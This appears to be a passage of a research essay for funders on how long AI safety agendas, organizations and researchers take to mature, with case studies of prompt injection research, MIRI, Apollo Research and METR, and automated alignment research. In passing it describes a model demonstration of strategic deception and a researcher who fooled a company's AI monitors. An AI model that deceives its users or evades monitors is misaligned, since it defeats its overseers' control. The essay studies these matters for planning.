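The agenda has not yet become routine practice. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), a position paper from the same month, proposes pilot audits on medium-sized open models as an intermediate step, along with shared tools and ways to measure how much of a model an audit covers. An outside auditor inspecting a frontier model in 2026 would therefore rely on methods that the model's developer had mostly worked out itself.

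| Milestone | Indirect prompt injection | Many interacting agents | Interpretability in pre-release audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem stated | February 2023 | 2020 (February 2025 for today's agents) | November 2019 |
| Test bed exists | December 2023 (June 2024 for agents with tools) | 2021 (2024 for language models) | March 2025 |
| Method works on the test bed | June 2024 | 2024, in a narrow setting | March 2025 |
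| Developer uses a method on a deployed system | July 2024 | No clear case | September 2025 |
| Time from first to last | 17 months | More than 5 years so far | About 70 months |
| How firm the dates are | Fairly firm | Judgement about which work counts | Judgement about which work counts |

Research on prompt injection has probably moved about as fast as an agenda can. Vulnerable products were already on sale, an attack takes a few lines of text, and a computer can count the successes. Hanson could fairly cite it in favour of waiting, because researchers started after the problem had emerged and had a defence in a product within a year and a half. But the defence OpenAI deployed that July barely worked, and in October 2026, 44 months after the problem appeared in print, attacks still succeed. A funder who needs a usable method from an agenda should allow between one and a half and six years,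 and should expect the low end only when failures are easy to produce and count.

### Why more people help less than expected

How far a late funder can catch up by hiring more researchers depends on serial depth, the number of research steps that must happen one after another.

Google's work on Gemini involved such steps. Shi and colleagues first wrote a large variety of realistic conversations, which many people could have done at once. They then had to find attacks that worked on the current model, use these to produce examples of safe behaviour, train the new model on the examples, and attack the new model. Each step needed the output of the one before, so extra staff could not have attacked the new model before it was trained. The last step was also necessary, because old attacks that had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, and Shi and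 colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested only those attacks.

Suppose an agenda has 12 months of steps that must follow one another and 120 person-months of work that people can share. Then:

time in months = 12 + 120 ÷ number of people

| People | Serial steps (months) | Shared work (months) | Total (months) | Person-months of salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
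| 5 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 180 |
| 20 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 360 |
| 60 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 840 |

Increasing the staff twelvefold, from 5 people to 60, cuts the time by less than a factor of three. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to human checks on fast software. If everyone stays on the payroll throughout, as the last column assumes, going from 20 people to 60 saves four months and costs an extra 480 person-months of salary.

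If the foundation needs results in 30 months and starts today, seven people are enough. If it waits a year for better evidence, it needs 20 people to finish in the remaining 18 months. If it waits 16 months, it needs 60. If it waits 18 months, the serial steps alone will take all 12 remaining months, so the foundation will be late however much it spends.

The formula is too simple. It assumes that shared work never overlaps with the serial steps. If all of it could overlap, 20 people would finish in about 12 months instead of 18. The formula also treats people as interchangeable and ignores the time they spend explaining things to one another, which makes large teams look faster than they are. It assumes the agenda ends, but work on prompt injection won't end as long as attackers keep inventing attacks. AI systems that do research might also shorten the serial steps.

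The most doubtful assumption is that the serial part has a fixed length. When a step requires finding the right idea, nobody knows how long it will take, and adding researchers may shorten it if they think differently enough to try different approaches.

### An institute that judged its agenda too slow

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began working in about 2003 on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2013 it concentrated on a theoretical agenda called Agent Foundations, and in 2017 it added a programme that involved much more engineering. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 push had "largely failed".

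In its January 2024 strategy statement, MIRI said that the whole alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Yet in a poll a few months earlier, its researchers' median estimate was that AI with general human-level abilities was nine years away. In other words, MIRI had concluded that it was already too late to start this research.

If research will take too long, one can try to speed it up or postpone the date by which people need it. MIRI chose to try to postpone the date, partly because it thought the research would take too long and partly because policymakers and the public had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than it expected. It made its main aim an international agreement to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than humans. It used public communication to support that aim and gave research a lower priority.

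MIRI also took years to change direction. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned to policy and public communication in 2023. In June 2024 it announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team, after considering whether to keep the group as an independent project within MIRI's legal and financial structure (MIRI, 2024). Commenters on the announcement reported that the researchers still had no new institutional home and that an organization set up to support several of them had raised little money. In December, MIRI wrote that it had spent much of the past year hiring and training new staff (MIRI, 2024).

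The results came in 2025 and included a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a draft international agreement. By the end of that year, MIRI had about seven people working on communications and a separate governance team, and it still did a small amount of alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Money was not the main constraint, since the institute had about two years of reserves in late 2024, when it was still hiring. In 2026 it received a further $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). A well-funded institute with a clear new plan thus needed about two years to produce its main new work.

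None of this proves that MIRI was right about the research. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in the strategy statement itself. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run, and wanted more experimental work that could support safety standards. One reader of the statement replied that ideas can arrive suddenly after years in which nothing seems to happen, as special relativity did, and that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. If that is true, the field's slow progress so far is weak evidence that it must stay slow. The chance of a sudden breakthrough is also a poor basis for a funder's deadline, because nobody can schedule one.

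### Whether early agendas go stale

A funder who accepts all of this might still hold back, because an agenda that begins before the systems exist may describe the wrong systems. Sempere thought this had happened to the early arguments about AI risk. In the three agendas above, descriptions of the problem and methods of testing have lasted better than particular attacks, defences and scores.

Prompt injection is a mild test of the objection, because work on it started after the first vulnerable products were out. But agents have changed a great deal since 2023, and attackers still use the fault that Greshake and colleagues described. AgentDojo also remains in use. *NetInjectBench* (July 2026) lists it among the influential test beds, and *StepGuard* (August 2026) tests its defence on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer test bed with longer and more open-ended tasks. OpenAI has kept working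 on the instruction hierarchy despite its poor start, and its *Instruction hierarchy challenge* compares a newly trained model with GPT-5 Mini.

Some of what carried over is older than language-model agents. Shi and colleagues trace the weakness to "adversarial examples", inputs that researchers had been designing to fool machine-learning systems since about 2013. That work taught researchers to test a defence with attacks made specifically to defeat it. A good part of the work done in the 17 months was therefore possible because other people had spent ten years on image classifiers. This counts against waiting, since nobody in 2013 could have said that the research would one day protect an email assistant.

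The specific attacks and defences became outdated. One early defence looked for statistically unusual text, which made sense when attacks consisted of random-looking characters. Attackers can now write malicious text in ordinary prose, and the best of these attacks got past that defence more than 90% of the time in Google's tests. Dziemian and colleagues complain that fixed benchmarks still test old attacks on models that hardly matter any more, and they plan to update theirs every quarter. If a funder pays to build a test bed but not to maintain it, the test bed may be of little use after two years.

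In research on interacting agents, the concepts have carried over to current agents better than the experimental results. The concepts of conflict, collusion and coordination failure come largely from game theory and economics, and they apply to both traders and language models. But the small agents in Melting Pot learned everything from reward inside a simple game, whereas current agents start with language and extensive knowledge about people, and many run on copies of the same few models. An agent may be much more or less likely to cooperate with a copy of itself than with a different agent, and Melting Pot could provide little evidence about this.

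Interpretability researchers have kept the field's central idea, that they can find meaningful parts inside a network and trace how they work together, but they have had to replace one of their first methods. In image classifiers, they could often say what a single artificial neuron responded to, such as a curve or a dog's head. Neurons in language models more often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Each set of these has to be trained for a particular model and goes out of date with it, but the people who know how to build them can start on the next model.

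## How long it takes to grow an organization

A few experienced researchers with some money can start an agent-safety organization and produce something useful in about half a year. It takes about two or three years for the organization to produce results regularly and have people besides its founders who can supervise newcomers.

Two young organizations have published enough about themselves to date the steps in their growth. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether AI systems deceive the people they work for. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in Berkeley, measures what AI agents can do without human help. Both succeeded, and organizations that run out of money in their first year rarely publish their histories, so these two probably grew faster than a funder should expect of the next group.

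### From a founding grant to the first results

On 30 May 2023 Apollo Research announced a starting team of eight, though one had already left and another would not arrive for some months. It had enough money to begin but expected to be $1.4 million short in its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) dates the funder's $1,535,480 grant to June, so Apollo's first substantial funding came within about a month of the announcement.

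Apollo took far longer to settle its legal form. It began under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that lends a new group its legal status and handles its donations. Apollo planned to leave the sponsor after 6 to 12 months. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), its American foundation gained nonprofit status only in the last quarter of 2024. In January 2026, nearly 32 months after the launch, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but has a stated public purpose.

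METR also started inside another organization. According to the announcements collected in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group, hired Beth Barnes in 2022 and hosted her evaluation team. The team announced in September 2023 that it would become independent.

None of this seems to have delayed the research much. Barnes's team was still part of ARC when it tested GPT-4, before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. Apollo launched five months before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and had a demonstration ready for it, showing a language model that strategically deceived its user when put under pressure. A funder who can find a host organization can mostly ignore the time it takes to set up a legal entity when estimating the lead time.

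These results came quickly partly because the researchers were already experienced. Many of Apollo's founders had worked together before and already agreed on an agenda, and several of METR's senior people had been in AI safety since 2019 or earlier. The lead time would be several years longer if it included their training. LawZero had a similar head start. Yoshua Bengio, who launched it in Montreal in June 2025 to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, had directed research for about thirty years. A funder who hopes to match Apollo's five months has to find a similar team that is available.

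Even with such a team, Apollo's first year was uneven. Apollo Research (2024) describes an attempt to build a new interpretability method from scratch in about nine months, with mostly negative results. The interpretability team kept its work private for six months because it feared the work might help companies build more powerful AI, and the lack of outside feedback did more harm than Apollo had expected. Apollo also had no official advisers until April 2024, which it later called a mistake.

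### Access to computers and models

Computing time has been fairly easy to get. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that the big AI companies give METR free computing credits, but no money, for helping to test their models. Access to an unreleased model is harder to get, because the company has to trust the people who examine it.

Apollo built up that trust in stages. In its first year it did pre-launch testing of a service that lets OpenAI's customers train models further. By 18 months it had tested o1, then one of the most capable models, before its public release. METR went further in the risk report it published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how its staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received private information about how the companies used them. One METR researcher spent several weeks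 inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort.

An organization founded in a hurry today could copy much of METR's software, some of which is public. But it would probably wait a year or more before a company let one of the organization's staff attack the company's internal monitors. Companies may grant such access sooner now that outside evaluators are publicly debated, but a late founder would be depending on that.

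### A second layer of supervisors

Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one) in about eight months of its first year. It reported that newcomers were typically ready to contribute to its main projects within one or two weeks. This is much faster than the months of retraining estimated earlier, most likely because Apollo hired people who could already do the work.

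At first, two founders guided all the research at Apollo Research. Marius Hobbhahn advised the team that tested models, and Lee Sharkey advised the interpretability team, according to an early hiring notice. More than two years after the launch, this had hardly changed for the larger team. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, a job advertisement online in October 2025, shows Hobbhahn, the chief executive, managing eleven people, although they led their own projects. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a separate monitoring team with two subteams, and a San Francisco office of three people that Apollo wanted to enlarge to more than ten by the end of the year. The founders can't supervise a growing office five thousand miles away every day, so a second layer of management probably formed late in Apollo's third year.

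METR has grown more slowly. In 2024 Barnes became head of research while a colleague ran the organization, according to a list of early posts by METR. METR had about 30 people in April 2026. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview with Barnes, reports 35 people in August, four years after she started.

| Step | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|
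| Work begins | May 2023 | 2022, inside ARC |
| First result that outsiders noticed | November 2023 (month 5) | March 2023 |
| Test of a leading model before release | December 2024 (month 18) | March 2023 |
| Leaves its host | January 2026 (month 32) | Announced September 2023 |
| Signs of a second layer | Late 2025 to May 2026 (about months 29 to 35) | From 2024 |

The foundation in the earlier example allowed 24 months to get a team working. Apollo's record suggests that this is enough time for experienced founders to build a group that can run good tests. It is probably not enough to build one that can also take in many newcomers when the need becomes urgent.

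### What hiring managers told MATS

An organization's absorption capacity is the number of new people it can supervise without a fall in quality. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. A shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others came up as a major bottleneck, even at organizations that had the money to hire.

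The shortage affects whom organizations hire. A group with little time for supervision can't risk a bad hire, so it looks for people who need hardly any, and it trusts the word of a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than publications or interviews. Junior researchers then struggle to get the supervision they need to become senior. Fellowships help because they let an organization watch someone work, but several interviewees thought three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some wanted trials of only four weeks, so that they could screen four or five times as many people. A month may well show whether someone fits a team but can hardly show whether she can choose her own research questions.

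John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, presents them as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose whom to interview, and it raises money to train researchers, so it benefits when people believe that researchers are scarce. However, MATS also published the complaint about three-month fellowships, which are roughly what it offers.

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), an earlier edition that reported 31 interviews, described a somewhat different shortage. Employers then mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. Groups with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money, and the need for managers became strong at around twenty staff. Few employers wanted people with their own new agendas, since most small groups existed to pursue their founder's ideas. By late 2025, most of the technical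 organizations expected people with new agendas to become more valuable within two years, because they thought AI would take over more of the daily experimental work. Teichman told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how the 2024 edition held up.

In 2023, Apollo said that it could manage more people but lacked the money to pay them. In 2026, Barnes said that METR was short of people even though it could raise the money. The comparison isn't clean, because these are different organizations and METR is better known to donors, but it fits a field where the tighter limit has shifted from money to supervisors.

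### How supervision limits growth

A simple model shows how fast a field can grow if every new senior researcher has to learn from an existing one. Each senior supervises *m* juniors at a time, for τ years. A share *f* of the juniors then become senior, and a share *a* of all seniors leave each year. If the numbers of seniors and juniors grow at the same steady rate *r*, then:

r + a = f·m·r ÷ (e^(rτ) − 1)

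The left side is the number of new seniors the field needs each year per existing senior, with *r* for growth and *a* to replace those who leave. The right side is the number that training supplies. In a field of constant size, this would be *f·m/τ*. With three juniors per senior, 40% of them becoming senior, and three years of training, that is 0.4 new seniors a year per existing senior. The exponential term lowers this number for a growing field, because the people finishing now started three years ago, when there were fewer seniors to take them on.

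If 10% of seniors leave each year, the solution is r ≈ 0.195, a continuous growth rate equivalent to about 21% a year. The number of seniors then doubles in about 3.6 years. The table changes one input at a time and keeps *f* at 0.4.

| Juniors per senior | Years of training | Seniors leaving each year | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10% | 21% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 10% | 38% | 2.1 |
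| 4 | 3 | 10% | 29% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 10% | 13% | 5.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 20% | 14% | 5.4 |

All the inputs are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured what share of junior safety researchers go on to supervise others, and the growth rate depends heavily on that share. Comparing the rows is therefore more useful than relying on any single one. Cutting a year from training speeds growth more than giving each senior a fourth junior, and a field that loses a fifth of its seniors each year grows about a third more slowly than one that loses a tenth.

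The equation also shows why assigning more juniors to each senior is a poor remedy, since growth depends on *f* and *m* only through their product. If an organization doubles the juniors per senior from three to six, and the thinner supervision halves the share who become senior, the field grows no faster but pays twice as many juniors.

### How fast the field has grown

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed public count of technical AI safety staff. McAleese listed organizations and estimated the staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, ending with what he calls an intuitive guess. His total for 2025 was 604 full-time equivalents. His estimate for 2022 was about 300, so the field appears to have doubled in three years, growing 26% a year. A curve fitted to his data from 2010 onwards gives 21% a year.

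That 21% matches the first row of the model only by coincidence. The model's inputs are guesses, and McAleese counted everyone, whereas the model is about senior people.

Readers found problems with McAleese's method. He gave each organization its 2025 staff for every year since its founding, so he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. A reader who remembered 2015 thought the field had at most 30 people that year, compared with about 50 on the curve, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Inflating the early years makes growth look slower than it was. His newer list has 386 people in 2022, and growth from there to 604 in 2025 is only 16% a year. Starting from the old estimate of 300 instead gives 26%, which is probably too high because the newer list includes organizations that the old one missed. The true rate for those three years may well lie between 16% and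 26%.

The total may also be too low. One reader noticed that McAleese kept revising past years upwards, and inferred that the true 2025 count might be 50 to 100% higher, between 900 and 1,200. An undercount matters less for the growth rate if it affects every year about equally.

About 40% of the people on the list worked at organizations founded in 2023 or later, so new groups account for a large part of the growth. Each new group needs at least one person who can set direction, usually someone who was supervising juniors elsewhere.

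McAleese's list has 100 people at three organizations that mainly test models (METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute), but only 11 people, in two groups, under "multi-agent alignment". Each organization has a single label, so people elsewhere surely work on interacting agents too. But if one in four of those 11 is senior, the two groups have about three supervisors and room for perhaps nine juniors. A foundation that put $50 million into the subject now would have trouble finding anyone to train the researchers it funded.

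### Why late money buys less

Suppose the foundation wants six more senior researchers for agent-safety work. With the inputs in the first row, it has to train 15 juniors for three years, under five supervisors, to get six seniors. If it needs them in 30 months, it should have started six months ago, and more money can't get them through the same training on time.

The foundation can still hire people who are already senior, but they have become expensive. In 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 a year. In March 2026 METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, an advertisement for a similar job, offered $250,000 to $450,000, with much more possible for very experienced people. The middle of the range rose by about a third, so a budget that paid for four researchers in 2024 paid for three in 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that the organization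 was "investing heavily in hiring". By August METR was offering up to $503,000, and Barnes still couldn't find enough people.

A shortage of supervisors is only one cause of these salaries. The AI boom also raised pay for good machine-learning researchers in general, and safety groups compete for the same people. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* reports that OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 for one safety researcher in May 2026. A funder who waits has to pay the higher salaries regardless of what caused them.

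Hiring a senior researcher from another safety group also leaves that group's juniors without a supervisor. The field gains only if the new work is enough of an improvement on the old to make up for what is lost in changing subject. That may be true when someone leaves a stale agenda to work on agents, but hardly when someone moves from METR to Apollo.

Early money can also free up the time of existing supervisors. Apollo kept an average of nine months' spending in reserve during 2024, and its leaders spent so much time raising money that technical work and management suffered. It had also lost candidates to industry because it couldn't make offers quickly or with certainty. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a further grant of $2,178,700, but at the end of 2024 Apollo was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year. The people raising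 money also supervised researchers, so a three-year grant would have given Apollo more supervision without new hires.

### Organizations that hire experience

Some organizations have grown much faster than the model allows. McAleese lists 50 technical staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, and 29 at Goodfire, an interpretability company that started in 2024. AISI reports that it evaluated 16 AI models in its first year. Both organizations hired people who had trained elsewhere instead of waiting three years for juniors to mature, which a government or a company with investors can do quickly.

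Large AI companies have a further advantage because they already employ many senior engineers. Teichman's interviewees said that the companies mostly fill the jobs that turn safety research into working products with their own staff, who already know the systems. A few large organizations had enough supervisors to grow but couldn't get permission to add posts, which an alarmed executive could quickly grant. Companies can also reassign staff in an emergency, without waiting for a grant or a fellowship cohort.

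Hanson could reasonably cite all this in favour of waiting. The model assumes that the field trains all its own seniors. If experienced people from security, machine learning and other fields instead replaced every senior who left, growth in the first row would rise from 21% to about 30% a year, and the doubling time would fall to 2.6 years. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions one such recruit, the economist Tom Cunningham, who joined from OpenAI, where he was a data scientist.

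A foundation can rely on large employers more for some problems than for others. A company has good reason to assign experienced engineers to prompt injection, because a hijacked email assistant embarrasses the company that sells it. It has less reason to study how its agents interact with other companies' agents, a problem for which no single company is clearly responsible. The foundation could therefore wait for evidence with some confidence when a failure would damage a single company's product. If it waited for evidence about interactions among many companies' agents, it would be relying on the few supervisors who already work on the subject and any juniors they had started to train by then.

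## Whether AI researchers shorten these times

The estimates so far assume that people do the research. If AI systems could do it instead, the foundation might need to train far fewer people, and it would have much less reason to start early.

One argument for delaying spending is that AI systems will soon do most safety research. Once one system can do it, its owner can run thousands of copies and move them all to a new topic by changing their instructions, whereas a person who changes topic needs months of retraining. The time it takes to train people would then no longer limit how much safety research gets done. On this argument, a funder should invest its money now and spend it later on computing power to run these systems.

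In the earlier example, the foundation has to start by month 6 to have a team ready in month 30. If it could rent AI researchers and get useful results from them within 3 months, it could start as late as month 27. That would give it more than two years to watch the evidence before choosing a problem.

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought defend a version of this in its podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems automate AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. They argue that philanthropists should spend most of their money during that period, because AI that truly substitutes for human labour would remove the hiring problems that now make organizations hard to scale. They also think well-invested money could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times. They find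 the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, and they describe their work on the question as early-stage research. MacAskill worries that the argument fails if giving money away well depends on learning step by step from real-world experience, which AI labour cannot speed up.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply published by the grant-making platform Manifund, says MacAskill's draft estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. The reply argues for 30–50%. It predicts that saved money will compete with a large amount of other money, since many future donors already hold shares in AI companies. It also argues that new organizations need calendar time to work out what to do and to earn trust. Both sides would therefore spend some of the money now, but they disagree about how much.

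### Research that a computer can score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence for the argument. The study came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher. It covered ten failures: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request), prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

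Five AI agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small language model, trained it for about half an hour on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. The score for each test was the share of the safety gap that the new training closed:

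share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap to the maximum of 100%. Chen and colleagues combined several tests of each failure with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a model makes no progress on at least one of them, so an agent couldn't score well by solving only one.

The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers, averaging 2.5 years in the field, spent up to eight hours each devising methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours before their best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with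 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them, while the agents were judged on the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which probably did well by luck. People who could run 150 experiments would surely have done better too, but they would have cost far more, since the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour and an agent cost about $4.

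In another experiment, 30 runs began with an idea from one of the human researchers and 30 let the agents choose their own approach. The two sets did about equally well, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. If that were true of research in general, it would matter a great deal, because experienced researchers take the longest to train. But the guidance in this experiment was only a suggested method. People had already chosen which ten failures to work on, and had chosen and validated the tests. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that qualification.

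### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got a very different result with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so that an agent couldn't look up the answers. For each question, they gave the agent six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. The researchers who had spent months on that question then graded the agent's paper.

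The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after trials on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for model use. In dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. They pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

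Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who know that an AI system wrote a paper may be harder on it. However, a second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, so their result may soon change.

Both studies used the same model, so most of the difference probably comes from the task. Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after each attempt, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer and when an approach had failed. An essay by a member of Apollo Research, *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, similarly finds current models surprisingly poor at conceptual work and says they seem to try to give some answer rather than a good one. The employers MATS interviewed likewise expected people with their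 own research agendas to become more valuable as AI took over daily experiments.

### What the developers report about themselves

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure shows how much the researchers use agents but not how much useful work the agents do.

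Other figures from OpenAI show that people still do much of the directing. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities.

Anthropic's published figures also show more progress in engineering than in replacing researchers. In June 2026, the company said that Claude wrote about 80% of its code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). But when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July, it concluded that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and had not crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Later models may do better. No outsider has verified either company's figures, and both have commercial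 reasons to make their models look useful.

### Retraining people

AI help should shorten the first stage of retraining the most. A software engineer who wants to run experiments on agents can now have an agent build the simulated office, search the literature and explain why a training run crashed. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. If a newcomer can get that kind of help from AI, the two to five months estimated earlier for an engineer might fall to one to three. A foundation may also need fewer people at this level, since agents can run many of the experiments.

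A project lead has to recognize when a question is no longer worth pursuing, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were bad at this. An assistant that cannot do it reliably is unlikely to teach it. Faster experiments might still help people learn, because a newcomer who can test six ideas in the time one used to take will see more of them fail. But if an organization gives all its routine experiments to agents, newcomers may lose the work through which earlier researchers developed their judgement. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. For now, a funder has little reason to shorten the estimates for project leads by much, or to shorten those for people who set research direction at all.

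### Building an agenda

Chen and colleagues' agents could start only after somebody had built a test bed, so they automate the step from there to a method that works on it. In the earlier histories of prompt injection and interpretability, a working method appeared at the same time as the test bed, so automating that step would have saved very little of the 17 or 70 months.

This comparison makes the argument look somewhat weaker than it is, because the first defences against prompt injection were poor and researchers have been trying to improve them since. AI agents could be very useful for that work, which consists largely of inventing attacks, training against them and counting how many still succeed. They can also write much of the software for a new test bed, but they are less likely to determine what a healthy market of interacting agents looks like.

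Some experiments on agents also take a long time to run. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. More copies of an AI researcher can start more runs at once, but each run still takes days.

The imaginary agenda used earlier, with 12 months of serial steps and 120 person-months of shared work, shows how these effects combine. Suppose half of the serial time is spent running experiments, a quarter choosing what to try next and a quarter checking results. Suppose also that AI runs the experiments four times as fast and does three-quarters of the shared work in negligible time. The table shows how long five people would need, and when they would have to start to finish by month 30.

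| Five people and | Serial experiments (months) | Choosing and checking (months) | Shared work (months) | Total (months) | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 6 | 6 | 24 | 36 | Six months ago |
| AI help | 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 13.5 | Month 16.5 |
| AI help, with checking twice as slow | 1.5 | 9 | 6 | 16.5 | Month 13.5 |
| Instant AI labour for experiments and shared work | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Month 24 |

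With these invented inputs, five people with AI help finish in slightly under 14 months, the time 60 people needed without it. That is a strong argument for waiting. But every row counts time from when five competent people are already at work. If one of them still has to learn how to choose the questions, the foundation has to add that time.

### Growing an organization

A new organization can use AI agents to write code, draft grant reports and do some of the work of junior staff. If it needs ten employees instead of twenty, it has much less recruiting to do. It still has to find founders who can work together, decide whom to hire, choose a legal form and persuade a developer to let it examine unreleased models. Apollo took 18 months to reach its first published pre-release test of a leading model, and its researchers' coding speed was probably not the main reason it took that long.

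Organizations also need time to learn how to use AI labour well. The Apollo member's essay proposes grants that grow with the evidence. An organization might receive $5 million for a first year, including $3 million for computing, to show that spending more on automated research produces more safety by an agreed measure. If it succeeded, it would receive $14 million, and then $108 million. Later steps could take only a few months each, but a funder who had saved $100 million for AI labour could still spend a year finding out whether a single research pipeline was worth the money.

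That year could be most of the time available. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at METR, thinks perhaps a year or less will pass between the automation of AI research and AI too powerful to control. According to Wiblin, who interviewed her in October 2025, she recommends spending the time before then on things with inherently long lead times. She noted that the major AI companies plan to use AI labour for safety but have not said what fraction of it they will commit.

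Some of an organization's work may take longer because of AI. The Next Web reports that as Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became the constraint, which the company called an example of Amdahl's law. In a small safety group, senior researchers' time could become the constraint in the same way. In the earlier growth model, a field grew 21% a year if each senior supervised three juniors. If checking agents' work took a third of that supervision time, each senior could supervise only two juniors and growth would fall to 13%. If agents instead answered enough of the juniors' questions that each senior could supervise a fourth, growth would rise to 29%. So AI labour could speed up or slow down the training of new seniors, depending on whether it saves more of the current seniors' time than it uses.

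### Access to the strongest models

A plan to buy AI labour later assumes that somebody will sell it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI, which had already paused some training that summer, restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems because early evidence suggested dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week, across the training experiments it analysed, computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and computing power used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

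OpenAI's researchers could move to other work because the company had other models and other uses for its computers. A nonprofit has fewer options if it designed its research around one company's best model. Its work may also look dangerous to that company, since an agent that invents attacks to test a defence behaves much like one preparing to use them.

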